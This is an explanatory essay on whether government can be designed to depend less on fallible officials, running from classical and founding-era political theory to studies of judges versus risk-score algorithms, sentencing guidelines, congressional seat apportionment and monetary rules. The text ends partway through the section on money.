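# Can a government be designed so that it does not consist of fallible people?

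## What would it mean for a government not to consist of fallible people?

Political philosophers have long asked how far good design can free a government from the faults of the people who run it. A government is the set of offices and procedures through which a society makes and enforces binding decisions. People have always filled the offices, and they make mistakes, favour their friends and look after themselves. The two broad remedies are to find better people or to arrange the offices so that less depends on who fills them. Written law, divided powers, juries and elections are all partly attempts at the second. More recently, governments have handed some decisions over entirely to formulas and computer programs.

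In the most extreme version, no fallible person would decide anything. Nobody has built such a government, and it isn't obvious what would count as one. A tax office that applies a formula still employs hundreds of people, but their opinion of a taxpayer doesn't change the bill. It could be described as a government without fallible people, or as one whose fallible people did their work earlier, when they wrote the formula. Most of the writers who started this argument wanted only a state that would keep working tolerably well under ordinary or bad officials.

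### Error and self-interest

*Human Fallibility and the Separation of Powers* (Crowe, 2016) distinguishes four defects that make officials fallible. They know too little, so a minister who caps rents cannot foresee how a million landlords and tenants will respond. They are biased, so a legislator reads a study less critically if it favours the party's policy. They give their own interests extra weight, like a mayor who routes a bypass away from their own street. And they give in to temptation, as when a finance minister cuts taxes just before an election despite sincerely believing that the deficit must fall. A fifth defect, which is not on Crowe's list, is inconsistency between like cases. For example, two judges read the same file, and one gives six months and the other two years. Either sentence might look defensible alone, so the fault shows only when somebody compares them.

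Ignorance, bias and inconsistency are mostly honest faults. Officials who could see their mistakes would usually accept remedies such as better information, a second reader or a checklist. Self-interest needs a different kind of remedy, because a mayor who wants to route a bypass for personal gain will use a better traffic model to do it more skilfully. The remedy has to change what the mayor stands to gain, who else must agree, or who finds out. Weakness of will falls somewhere in between, since a finance minister might welcome a rule made in advance. Remedies can also conflict. A judge whom nobody can dismiss does not have to please a paymaster, but can also stay on the bench for decades while honestly misreading the law.

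Crowe offers the separation of powers, the division of government among branches that check one another, as a response to all four defects. It addresses self-interest better than ignorance, because three branches that each lack the facts still lack them together. On ignorance, Crowe draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that stable general rules limit the damage by keeping officials from attempting plans that require more knowledge than they have.

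### Law in place of the ruler's will

*Human, All Too Human* (Crowe, 2015), an earlier version of the essay, links the worry about partiality to Aristotle, who asked in the fourth century BCE whether the best man or the best laws should rule. The case for the man is that laws are general and cannot provide for particular circumstances, an objection Plato had already made. Even in Egypt, where physicians followed written rules, they could change the treatment after the fourth day. The case for the laws is that passion sways every human ruler, even the best, while "law is reason without desire", as Aristotle writes in *Politics*. He presents much of this as the argument of opponents of absolute kingship, so it is hard to tell how much of it is his own view.

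The argument rests mainly on a comparison with medicine. A physician earns a fee by curing the patient and has no reason to treat anyone badly out of friendship, whereas magistrates do many things from spite and partiality. A patient who suspected the doctor of taking a bribe from an enemy would rather have the treatment in the book. This more or less implies that a good judge on the spot is better than a general rule, and that the rule is preferable because nobody can be sure of the judge's motives. The argument therefore addresses the problem of desire but not that of ignorance. Aristotle accepts the consequence that if someone appeared whose virtue exceeded everybody else's put together, a god among men, it would be absurd to make laws for that person, and the rest should gladly obey.

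Aristotle does not expect law to settle every matter. Officials trained by the law decide the rest using discretion, which is the room to decide a case by personal judgement. He would rather give that discretion to many people than to one. He argues that a large group is harder to corrupt, just as a large body of water is harder to taint than a small one, and that a whole assembly will seldom lose its temper at once.

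Han Fei, who died in 233 BCE, started from a bleaker premise. A modern *Introduction* to his thought includes his warning that a ruler cannot trust even a wife or a son, because some of the people closest to a ruler have reason to want him dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* places Han Fei in the *fa* tradition, named after a word for standards and laws, and notes that scholars often consider him its most significant figure.

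Han Fei's case for law rests partly on how rarely exceptional rulers appear. Chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi*, on the power that comes with position, says that sage kings and monstrous ones each appear perhaps once in a thousand generations. Nearly all rulers fall in between, and they will have order if they hold their position and keep to the law, and chaos if they give these up. Discarding law to wait for a sage therefore means accepting a thousand generations of disorder for one good one. The chapter compares governing by position and law to travelling by relay. With sound carriages and fresh horses posted every fifty *li* (about twenty kilometres), ordinary drivers can cover a thousand *li* in a day without waiting for a legendary charioteer.

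Han Fei seems to offer law as a remedy for mediocrity, much as Aristotle offers it as a remedy for passion. But Aristotle wants magistrates to be guardians and servants of the law, whereas Han Fei's law disciplines ministers and subjects on the ruler's behalf, and nobody holds the ruler to it. The system would therefore serve a monstrous ruler too, and Han Fei replies only that such rulers will be rare.

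### Laws that people make

The slogan for this project comes from the English republican James Harrington, who took the idea from Aristotle and the Roman historian Livy. In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), Harrington wrote that government, properly understood, is "the empire of laws, and not of men". He also saw the difficulty that those who make the laws "are but men", so an empire of laws would still seem to be indirect rule by men.

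Harrington's answer is a children's trick. Two girls share a cake by having one cut and the other choose. The cutter expects to get the smaller piece, so she cuts evenly. The trick works even when the girls value the cake differently. The cutter can make two pieces that are each worth half to her. The chooser's values for the two pieces add up to the whole, so at least one piece is worth half or more to her, and she takes it. Each girl gets at least half by her own reckoning, though neither was trying to be fair and no referee judged the pieces. This is a mechanism, meaning a set of rules that turns several people's actions into one outcome. Harrington builds a state on it. He supposes that about six of any twenty people will be wiser than the rest. Those six should debate and propose, and the other fourteen should decide. If one council does both jobs, its members will scramble for the cake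 among themselves.

The trick needs somebody to hold the girls to the bargain, and it only guards against selfishness. If both of them misjudge what is inside the cake, an even cut won't help. Thomas Hobbes also raised the need for enforcement. Harrington quotes his objection in *Leviathan* that law is only "words and paper" without the hands and swords of men, and replies that a cannon is only cold iron without a gunner, yet whole armies fear it. But this reply concedes that law needs people to enforce it. Harrington's real safeguard is that the magistrate who enforces the law must answer to the people for enforcing it lawfully.

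In 1775, in *The Letters of Novanglus*, John Adams credited the definition to Aristotle, Livy and Harrington. A year later, in *Thoughts on Government*, he turned it into practical advice for colonies that needed new constitutions. If good government is an empire of laws, he asks, "how shall your laws be made?" He answers that an elected assembly should make them, and that it should resemble the people closely enough to share their interests, but that no single assembly should have all the powers of government. He sees two dangers in a single assembly, error and self-interest. It is subject to fits of humour, passion and prejudice, and so reaches hasty and absurd results. It also grows avaricious and exempts itself from burdens it lays on others, and it grows ambitious and votes itself perpetual, as he says the Dutch assembly did by stages. A second chamber with a veto is supposed to help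 with both dangers, though it probably does more against haste and greed than against a prejudice that both chambers share.

The Massachusetts constitution, which John Adams drafted in 1779, separates legislative, executive and judicial powers "to the end it may be a government of laws and not of men". Adams was more candid in the preceding article, which promises citizens judges as impartial "as the lot of humanity will admit".

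By 1787 Adams was putting the case more strongly. In *Defence of the Constitutions of Government of the United States*, he argues that no people ever loved the public better than themselves and their friends, and that "it is the laws alone that really love the country". This figure of speech is fair enough when a law is being applied, since a general rule has no relatives to favour, but much less fair when the law is being drafted, since the people writing it may have relatives who stand to gain.

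### Designing for knaves

If a government needs people to make and apply its laws, its designer might at least assume the worst about them. David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) endorses a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest. Hume finds it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics" but "false in fact".

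His explanation is that people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains individuals, but a party member can always count on the party's approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else's. And since assemblies decide by majority, once self-interest sways a bare majority, the whole body acts as though it contained nobody honest. This is an objection to Aristotle's analogy of the tank of water. Aristotle raises the possibility of parties, but replies only that the many may be as good in character as the one. The disagreement depends on whether people's faults are independent, because adding members dilutes errors they make separately but protects an interest or party they share.

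In Hume's own example, a mechanism meant to work regardless of character still depends on it. He says the House of Commons had the formal power to take over the rest of the British constitution, because it controlled the money. It held back because the Crown had offices to hand out and enough individual members wanted them. His opponents called this corruption, but he thought some degree of it was necessary to the balance. He admits that the balance then depends on who the monarch or minister is, since the same amount of patronage can be too much in one person's hands and too little in another's.

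The best-known version of this argument is in *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of essays supporting the proposed United States constitution. James Madison writes there that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and that if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Since people are not angels and angels do not govern, a constitution must enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. Kant had written four years earlier that any master set over human beings would be another human being in need of a master. Madison considers elections the main control, but says experience has shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". Each department should have as little say as possible in appointing the others' members or setting their pay. He also writes that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so each department should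 have both the legal means and the personal motive to resist encroachment by the others.

The scheme needs officials who care about the powers of their own office. But Hume had already observed that people will go to greater lengths for a party than for themselves. When one party holds two departments, their officials' ambitions may not oppose each other.

Madison also rejects protecting a minority from a majority by creating a power independent of both, which hereditary and self-appointed governments claim to be. He calls this "a precarious security" because such a power may side with the unjust majority or turn on everyone. He had kings in mind, but the objection applies to any ruler whose virtue is supposed to come from being independent of the society it rules. He prefers a large republic with so many interests and sects that an oppressive majority would rarely form.

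### Four degrees of removal

These proposals, and later ones that go further, take people out of government to different degrees:

- Restrain officials. They still decide, but within law, under review and against rivals. Aristotle's magistrates and Madison's departments belong here.
- Combine many judgements. No single person's view settles the matter, because a vote, a jury or a cut-and-choose procedure produces the outcome from what many people do.
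- Execute decisions automatically. People decide in advance, and a formula or machine carries the decision out with no judgement at the point of use.
- Replace the decider. Something other than a person works out what to do in cases that nobody settled beforehand.

Removing people more fully isn't always an improvement. Executing rules automatically ends bribery of clerks and inconsistency between them, but it also applies a foolish rule every time. Replacing the people who make decisions could help the most, because it might address ignorance as well as self-interest, but it raises Madison's worry about an independent will.

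It also matters which roles people are removed from. People have five roles in any government: they choose its aims, write the specification (the explicit statement of what a decision-maker is to achieve and within what limits), apply it to cases, enforce the results, and amend the whole arrangement when it goes wrong. A design can remove people completely from one role and leave them in the others, as an ordinary speed camera does when it applies the speed limit to passing cars.

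| Where people enter | What happens with a speed camera |
|---|---|
| Choosing the aims | Legislators decide how much slower traffic they will accept for fewer deaths |
| Writing the specification | Officials set the limit, the margin above it, the exemptions and the site |
| Applying it | The device measures a speed and compares it with a threshold |
| Enforcing it | Clerks send the fine, and a court hears the owner who says someone else was driving |
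| Amending it | A council changes the limit or moves the camera |

Suppose the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour and a speed camera triggers at 56. That is a decision rule, a fixed procedure that turns stated inputs into a decision. A police officer at the roadside has discretion, and might wave on a friend or a frightened parent on the way to hospital. The camera triggers at the same speed for everyone, including the mayor, so applying the rule no longer depends on a fallible person.

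The legislators wanted less dangerous driving, but the camera measures speed, which is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. If the limit is 50, a driver doing 57 on an empty road at four in the morning gets a fine, while one who passes a school at 49 reading a phone does not. Self-interest can also affect where the cameras go. A council that is short of money may put them where they will bring in the most fines instead of where the crashes are, and making the cameras more accurate won't reveal this. Somebody has to notice and have the power to move them. The constitution of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts leaves the corresponding power over the government as a whole with the people, who may "reform, alter, or totally change" it. If no people held that power either, the limit on the road past the school would stay at 50 even if it turned out to be wrong.

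## Do fixed rules decide better than officials?

A speed camera's even-handedness is an advantage only if officials are less even-handed. Researchers can check this in courts that assign similar cases to judges more or less at random. If the judges interpret the law the same way, their results over a hundred or more cases should be similar.

### Judges in the same courthouse

People who fear persecution in their own country can ask an immigration judge in the United States for asylum, and those who lose usually face removal. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 of these judges between January 2000 and August 2004. The courts assign cases to balance workloads, without regard to merit, so two judges in the same building should see a similar mix of strong and weak claims. The authors compared the shares of applicants of the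 same nationality that judges in the same court granted asylum.

| Court and applicants | Lowest judge | Court average | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 52% | 84% |

The two New York judges worked in the same suite of offices. Chance differences in the cases judges drew can't explain gaps this large. The Los Angeles judges at the extremes heard 117 and 118 Chinese cases. If every judge there had been granting 36% of such claims, the standard error on 117 cases would be √(0.36 × 0.64 / 117), or about 4.4 percentage points, and roughly 95% of judges' grant rates would have fallen between 27% and 45%. The lowest judge's rate was six standard errors below the average, and the highest judge's was ten above it.

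Some of the variation was associated with the judges' backgrounds. Female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%, and the gap remained after the authors controlled for earlier careers and other factors. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on which judge a clerk assigned to the case.

None of this shows which judges were right. The authors say that a judge far from the average may be the one deciding fairly, and courts rarely learn what would have happened to the people they turned away or let in. Granting asylum to every Colombian, or to none, would remove the spread in Miami, but either rule would be terrible. The authors reject quotas and recommend better training and stronger appeals. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who replied in the same law review, also cautioned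 against drastic remedies.

### Formulas against experts

Rules and officials are easier to compare when the right decision later becomes known. A parole board that expects a prisoner to stay out of trouble will learn within a few years whether it was right. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour, and used the total to predict who would break parole.

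In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies that compared such formulas with expert judgement, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula did better in 64, the expert did better in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie.

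*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a formal meta-analysis of this literature. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experts very often did about as well as formulas, so it is a little too strong to say that formulas beat them. But even a formula that only matches the experts is cheaper, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

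That consistency explains part of the advantage. Suppose a judge's prediction is g + ε, where g is the judge's usual way of weighing the facts and ε is a random error from tiredness, mood or the previous case. If ε is unrelated to everything else, the judge's mean squared error equals the error of g alone plus the variance of ε. A formula that copied g would remove that variance without using any information the judge lacks. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan report that judges do treat similar cases differently from one day to the next.

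It also helps that g is often simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes an experiment in which British magistrates made bail decisions. A rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of them.

Meehl did allow an exception. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema this week, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg, the observer should ignore the formula. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes a similar case for letting judges override a rule when the data contain errors or the case has unusual features. But people may see exceptions where there aren't any, so a right to override could do more harm than good.

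### The bail study

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested an algorithm on this decision. The decision suits such a test because the law limits what the judge may consider. In New York City, the source of their main data, the legal question is whether the defendant will come back to court.

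The researchers had records of 758,027 people arrested by police between 2008 and 2013. They used part of the data to train an algorithm to predict risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. The algorithm built many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then compared its predictions with judges' decisions in cases that were not used for training.

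If an algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have failed to return. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Estimating the missing outcomes from released defendants who look the same in the records can make the algorithm look better than it is. The judge may have jailed someone over something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo, and that person would then be a worse risk than the released defendants used for the estimate.

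The researchers got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Cases are assigned almost at random, so the two judges see similar defendants. The later behaviour of the lenient judge's 90 is on record, so the researchers can work out what would have happened if the ten whom the algorithm rated riskiest had been jailed. That would leave 80 people free, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm's selection was better. This method works only for jailing additional people. There is no later behaviour to observe for defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much riskier these people were than their records suggested.

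In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to two details that suggest where the gains came from. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from the whole range of risk, rather than being the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. And a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, as expected from the argument about random error.

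Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges value, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction errors. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those errors occurred was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

### What judges did with the scores

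Kleinberg and colleagues' figures come from a simulation in which nobody could overrule the algorithm. Courts that adopted risk scores mostly left the final decision to the judge and used a simpler tool. The Public Safety Assessment, used in dozens of American jurisdictions, considers a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violence. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

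Such tools predict only moderately well. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would get 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial, giving the judge the assessment in some cases and withholding it in others. Their early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), reported little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when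 the judge had, but the rate of mistakes did not change. Always following the recommendation would have produced more mistakes, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have committed no crime. A large language model also made worse decisions than the judge, but this is weak evidence about current models, which have improved greatly since 2024.

In a larger trial in Utah, judges were much harsher than the tool, whereas the Wisconsin judge was more lenient. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 9,855 cases, and the tool recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of them. Judges released about 20% of these defendants when they could not see that recommendation and about 28% when they could. The underlying scores are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides how to turn them into advice. Some of what looks like a judge disagreeing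 with an algorithm may be a judge disagreeing with the local officials who set its thresholds.

Recommendations can make more difference in close cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. A judge presumably risks less by releasing someone who might offend if the official tool recommended release.

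Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were still lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which summarises their findings, adds that the expected gains in public safety did not appear. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had followed the scores strictly, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists the drawbacks as slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young. Youth is a good predictor of reoffending, but many judges also consider it a reason for mercy. A judge who departs from the score for that reason hasn't necessarily predicted badly, because the score wasn't designed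 to measure what the defendant deserves.

The best evidence on whether officials who override an algorithm catch real exceptions it misses comes from a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often rejected an algorithm's advice on pretrial release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges did not look worse just for releasing more people. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, the overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

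The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made good use of facts it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or drug problems. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk people after hearing about another defendant who had committed a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar politics and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could in principle let only its good judges override the algorithm, if it could identify them and persuade the others to accept this.

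The tool did worse than the judge in Wisconsin and better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies differed in their tools, places and tests. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured how well the tool and the judges ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as given, including the point at which they switched from release to bail. A formula that ranks people well can still produce bad decisions if someone sets that point in the wrong place.

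Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These studies give little support to the fear that judges would follow the scores without question. They also leave the large gains predicted by the 2018 simulation unproven, because judges who made the final decision often did not follow the advice.

### Sentencing by table

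The United States has also tried binding judges much more tightly. Before 1987, a federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to a high statutory maximum. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 set up a commission to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. Judges had to follow them unless they could justify a departure. The guidelines use a table with 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. A robbery starts at level 20. Brandishing a gun adds five levels and accepting responsibility can take off three, which makes 22. For somebody with little or no record, the table gives a sentence of 41 to 51 months.

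In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith compared judges who were randomly assigned cases from the same pool. The expected difference between two typical judges in average sentence fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987 to about 11%, or 3.9 months, between 1988 and 1993. The gap shrank by about a third as a percentage but only by a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer. These figures measure the sentences judges announced, but under the old system a parole commission decided how much of a sentence many prisoners served, and it may already have evened out some of the differences.

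In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges were finding facts that raised the sentence, and it made the guidelines advisory. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Crystal Yang used records of almost 400,000 defendants and found that the differences between judges had doubled since the ruling. Other things changed in both periods, but disparity fell when the guidelines became mandatory and rose when they became advisory, which is hard to attribute to coincidence.

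The table takes a charge and a set of facts, and prosecutors have great influence over both. A prosecutor who drops the gun from a robbery case takes five levels off the total before the judge consults the table. In *A Tale of Three Cities* (1992), Ilene Nagel and Stephen Schulhofer found lawyers in three federal districts using plea bargains to get around the guidelines this way. Judges could offset a harsh or lenient charge under the old system, but the guidelines made this harder.

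Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr, in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014), traced cases from arrest to sentence. Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes, and prosecutors' initial charges explained most of the gap. The odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence were 1.75 times as high for black defendants. Because the data come from after *Booker*, they show how much power prosecutors have but not how much of it came from the guidelines. Yang found more direct evidence, since prosecutors seemed to bring mandatory minimum charges selectively, depending on which judge had the case.

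Algorithms seem to have a similar effect. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin report what they observed in a large urban police department and a criminal court. When staff did adopt the new tools, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. This matters for any plan to take fallible people out of government, because less visible decisions are harder to check. A judge gives a sentence in open court, where people can compare it with other judges' sentences, but few people ever see the charges that a prosecutor decided not to bring.

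The studies support fixed rules most strongly where people agree on the outcome and can measure it. Bail comes closest to meeting those conditions. The law specifies what the judge should predict, the outcome is known within months, and there are thousands of similar cases to learn from, though rearrest is only a proxy for crime. Sentencing meets the conditions less well, because the guidelines made judges more alike without settling how much prison a robbery deserves. Much of what governments do meets them even less. A finance minister choosing between two budgets has only one economy to try them on, voters disagree about what the budget should achieve, and no clear outcome like a missed court date will show that the other budget was better.

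## Which government decisions already follow a formula, and how did they turn out?

The bail scores were mostly advice that judges could ignore. Governments have sometimes gone further and tried to make decisions by formula alone. The United States does this when it divides seats in Congress among the states. Britain tried it with growth in the money supply, the European Union with government borrowing, and Australia with debts that welfare recipients were said to owe the government. Of these, only the American seat formula has avoided serious trouble.

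### Seats in the House of Representatives

The US Constitution gives each state seats in the House of Representatives in proportion to its population, with a minimum of one. Exact shares are almost never whole numbers, so some have to be rounded up and others down. After the 2010 census, Minnesota's share of the 435 seats was 7.478 and North Carolina's was 13.458, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula*. Congress used to settle the rounding with a new law after each census, so members voted on laws that could eliminate their own seats. It passed no such law after the 1920 census, which the Census Bureau attributes to rural politicians who stood to lose influence as people moved to the cities.

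A 1929 law made the apportionment of House seats automatic, so Congress does not vote on the result. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Reapportionment of Representatives* (2006), requires the President to send Congress each state's population and the number of seats the formula gives that state.

Since 1941 the United States has divided House seats among the states by the Huntington-Hill method, also called equal proportions. Every state gets one seat. The other 385 are assigned one at a time, each to the state with the highest priority value, which is P / √(n(n+1)), where P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it already has. The Census Bureau's *How Apportionment is Calculated* (2021) writes n(n−1) instead, because its n includes the seat the state is about to gain. In 2020 the first of these seats went to California, whose priority value was 27,984,993 by the figures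 in Amstat News' *Demystifying Apportionment Computations for the US House of Representatives*. Several Census Bureau employees program the calculation independently, using four kinds of software, and colleagues check that the results match.

The square root comes from trying to make district sizes as equal as possible in percentage terms. Suppose states i and j have populations P and Q and hold a and b seats. If i gets the next seat, j's districts are larger than i's by a factor of (Q/b) / (P/(a+1)). If j gets it, i's districts are larger than j's by a factor of (P/a) / (Q/(b+1)). The first ratio is smaller exactly when P / √(a(a+1)) is greater than Q / √(b(b+1)), so the seat should go to the state with the higher priority value.

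Take three states that share ten seats and have ten million people between them. The table gives their priority values in thousands.

| State | Population | 2nd seat | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,470,000 | 4,575 | 2,641 | 1,868 | 1,447 | 1,181 | 998 |
| B | 2,080,000 | 1,471 | 849 | 600 | 465 | 380 | 321 |
| C | 1,450,000 | 1,025 | 592 | 419 | 324 | 265 | 224 |

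Each state starts with one seat, which leaves seven. The seven highest values are A's first five, B's 1,471 and C's 1,025. So A gets six seats, and B and C get two each. A just misses a seventh seat because its next value, 998, is less than C's 1,025.

Daniel Webster's method, which Congress has also used, divides by n + ½ instead of the square root. A's claim to a seventh seat is then 6,470 / 6.5, or 995, and C's claim to a second is 1,450 / 1.5, or 967, so the last seat goes to A. Giving the seat to C would leave a smaller percentage difference in district size. A's districts would have 49% more people than C's, whereas if A gets the seat, C's only district has 57% more people than A's. Giving the seat to A leaves a smaller gap in representatives per million people, 0.39 instead of 0.45.

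The Congressional Research Service lists a test of this kind for each of the main methods and concludes that the choice between them is arguably "a matter of judgment". In practice, the choice makes little difference. After the 2010 census, Webster's method would have moved one seat, from Rhode Island to North Carolina. Balinski and Young (1980) prefer Webster's method in *The Theory of Apportionment*. They calculate that over 19 censuses, Huntington-Hill would have over-represented small states by 3.38% on average, and Webster's method by 0.26%.

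Rounding can also produce results that look absurd. For half of the nineteenth century, Congress used a method that gave each state the whole number in its proportional share of seats, then gave the remaining seats to the states with the largest fractions. In 1881 the chief clerk of the Census Office reported that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but seven in a House of 300. Adding a seat to the House raised Alabama's share from 7.646 to 7.671, but the fractions of Illinois and Texas grew faster and overtook Alabama's.

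Balinski and Young proved that no method of dividing seats among states can always meet two requirements when there are at least four states and at least three more seats than states. Each state should get its exact share rounded up or down, and a state that grows relative to another should not lose a seat while the other gains one.

Their proof uses an example like this one, which leaves out the guaranteed first seat. Seven seats go to states W, X, Y and Z, whose exact shares are 5.01, 0.667, 0.667 and 0.656. W must get at least five seats, which leaves at most two for the other three states, so Z gets none because it is the smallest. At the next census the shares are 3.99, 1.995, 0.505 and 0.51. Now W can get at most four seats and X at most two. That leaves at least one seat, and Z gets it because its share is larger than Y's. W has therefore lost a seat to Z's gain of one, even though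 the ratio of W's population to Z's rose from 7.6 to 7.8.

People therefore have to choose which demand to give up. The American method always meets the second but can break the first. Balinski and Young would make the same choice, because taking a seat from a small state to keep a large state within one seat of its share can hurt the small state more than it helps the large one.

People also have to decide whom to count. Massachusetts sued in 1991 after losing a seat to Washington state because the count included federal employees stationed overseas. Ten years later Utah argued that the count should therefore also include its Mormon missionaries abroad. Both states lost their cases. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed leaving out undocumented immigrants and those with only temporary status. Census Bureau (2026) defends the proposal by arguing that living in a state involves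 "an element of allegiance". Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate that excluding only undocumented immigrants might have moved three seats, with California, Florida and Texas losing one each. Switching to Webster's method would have moved one seat in 2010. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) counts nearly 150,000 comments on the proposal.

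The formula has lasted partly because there is no independent fact about how many seats a state deserves. Montana persuaded a lower court in 1991 that another method would be fairer, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Congress's right to choose the method. Once Congress has chosen, the right number of seats for a state is whatever the method gives from a correct population count. A formula meant to control inflation can't be right by definition, because prices may rise even when the formula is followed.

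### Money

The American economist Milton Friedman blamed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for letting the money supply collapse in the Great Depression. In 1960 he proposed that the Federal Reserve should increase the money supply by the same percentage every year, whatever the economy was doing. *Mac or PC?* (Mankiw, 2007) quotes one of his last interviews, in which he still thought a computer could run monetary policy, perhaps by making M2, a measure that includes cash and most bank deposits, grow by 3% to 5% a year. Friedman accepted that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better, but thought this would be rare.

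He also had an explanation for why the Federal Reserve hadn't adopted his rule. In the Cato Institute's *Monetary Policy Structures*, he says that such a rule would make the Fed "a modest accounting agency" that might as well be a computer, and nobody would rank its chairman among the most important people in the country. In his view, the Fed's members therefore had no interest in adopting the rule.

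The rule is based on the identity M × V = P × Y, where M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how often the average dollar is spent in a year), P is the price level and Y is output. If output grows by 3% a year and velocity stays the same, 4% growth in money produces about 1% inflation. But if people decide to hold more money and velocity falls by 5%, total spending shrinks by about 1% despite the same 4% growth in money. Prices or output must then fall, and a computer running Friedman's rule would still keep money growing at 4%. The rule therefore works well only if velocity is steady or at least predictable.

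In the early 1970s economists at the Bank of England thought they could use equations to predict how much money people would want to hold. One concluded that the equations were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". But after the authorities lifted limits on bank lending in 1971, money grew much faster over the next two years than the equations could explain. Hacche re-examined the conclusion in light of this experience in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

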